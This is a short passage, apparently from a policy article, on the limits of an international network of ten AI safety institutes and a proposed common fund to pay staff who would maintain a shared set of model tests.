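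The network is a poor substitute for a laboratory or a monitor because it cannot order a member to test a model by a certain date, and it has no more access to models than its members can negotiate for themselves. China is not a member. The members also don't agree on what should come next. Five of the ten, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore, were among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian appeal.

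A small common fund would help with the more routine work. The ten institutes have an average budget of about $10 million, so if each contributed 5%, the network would have $5 million a year. That would pay for 11 people to maintain a shared set of tests, at the roughly $454,000 per post estimated for the US centre.
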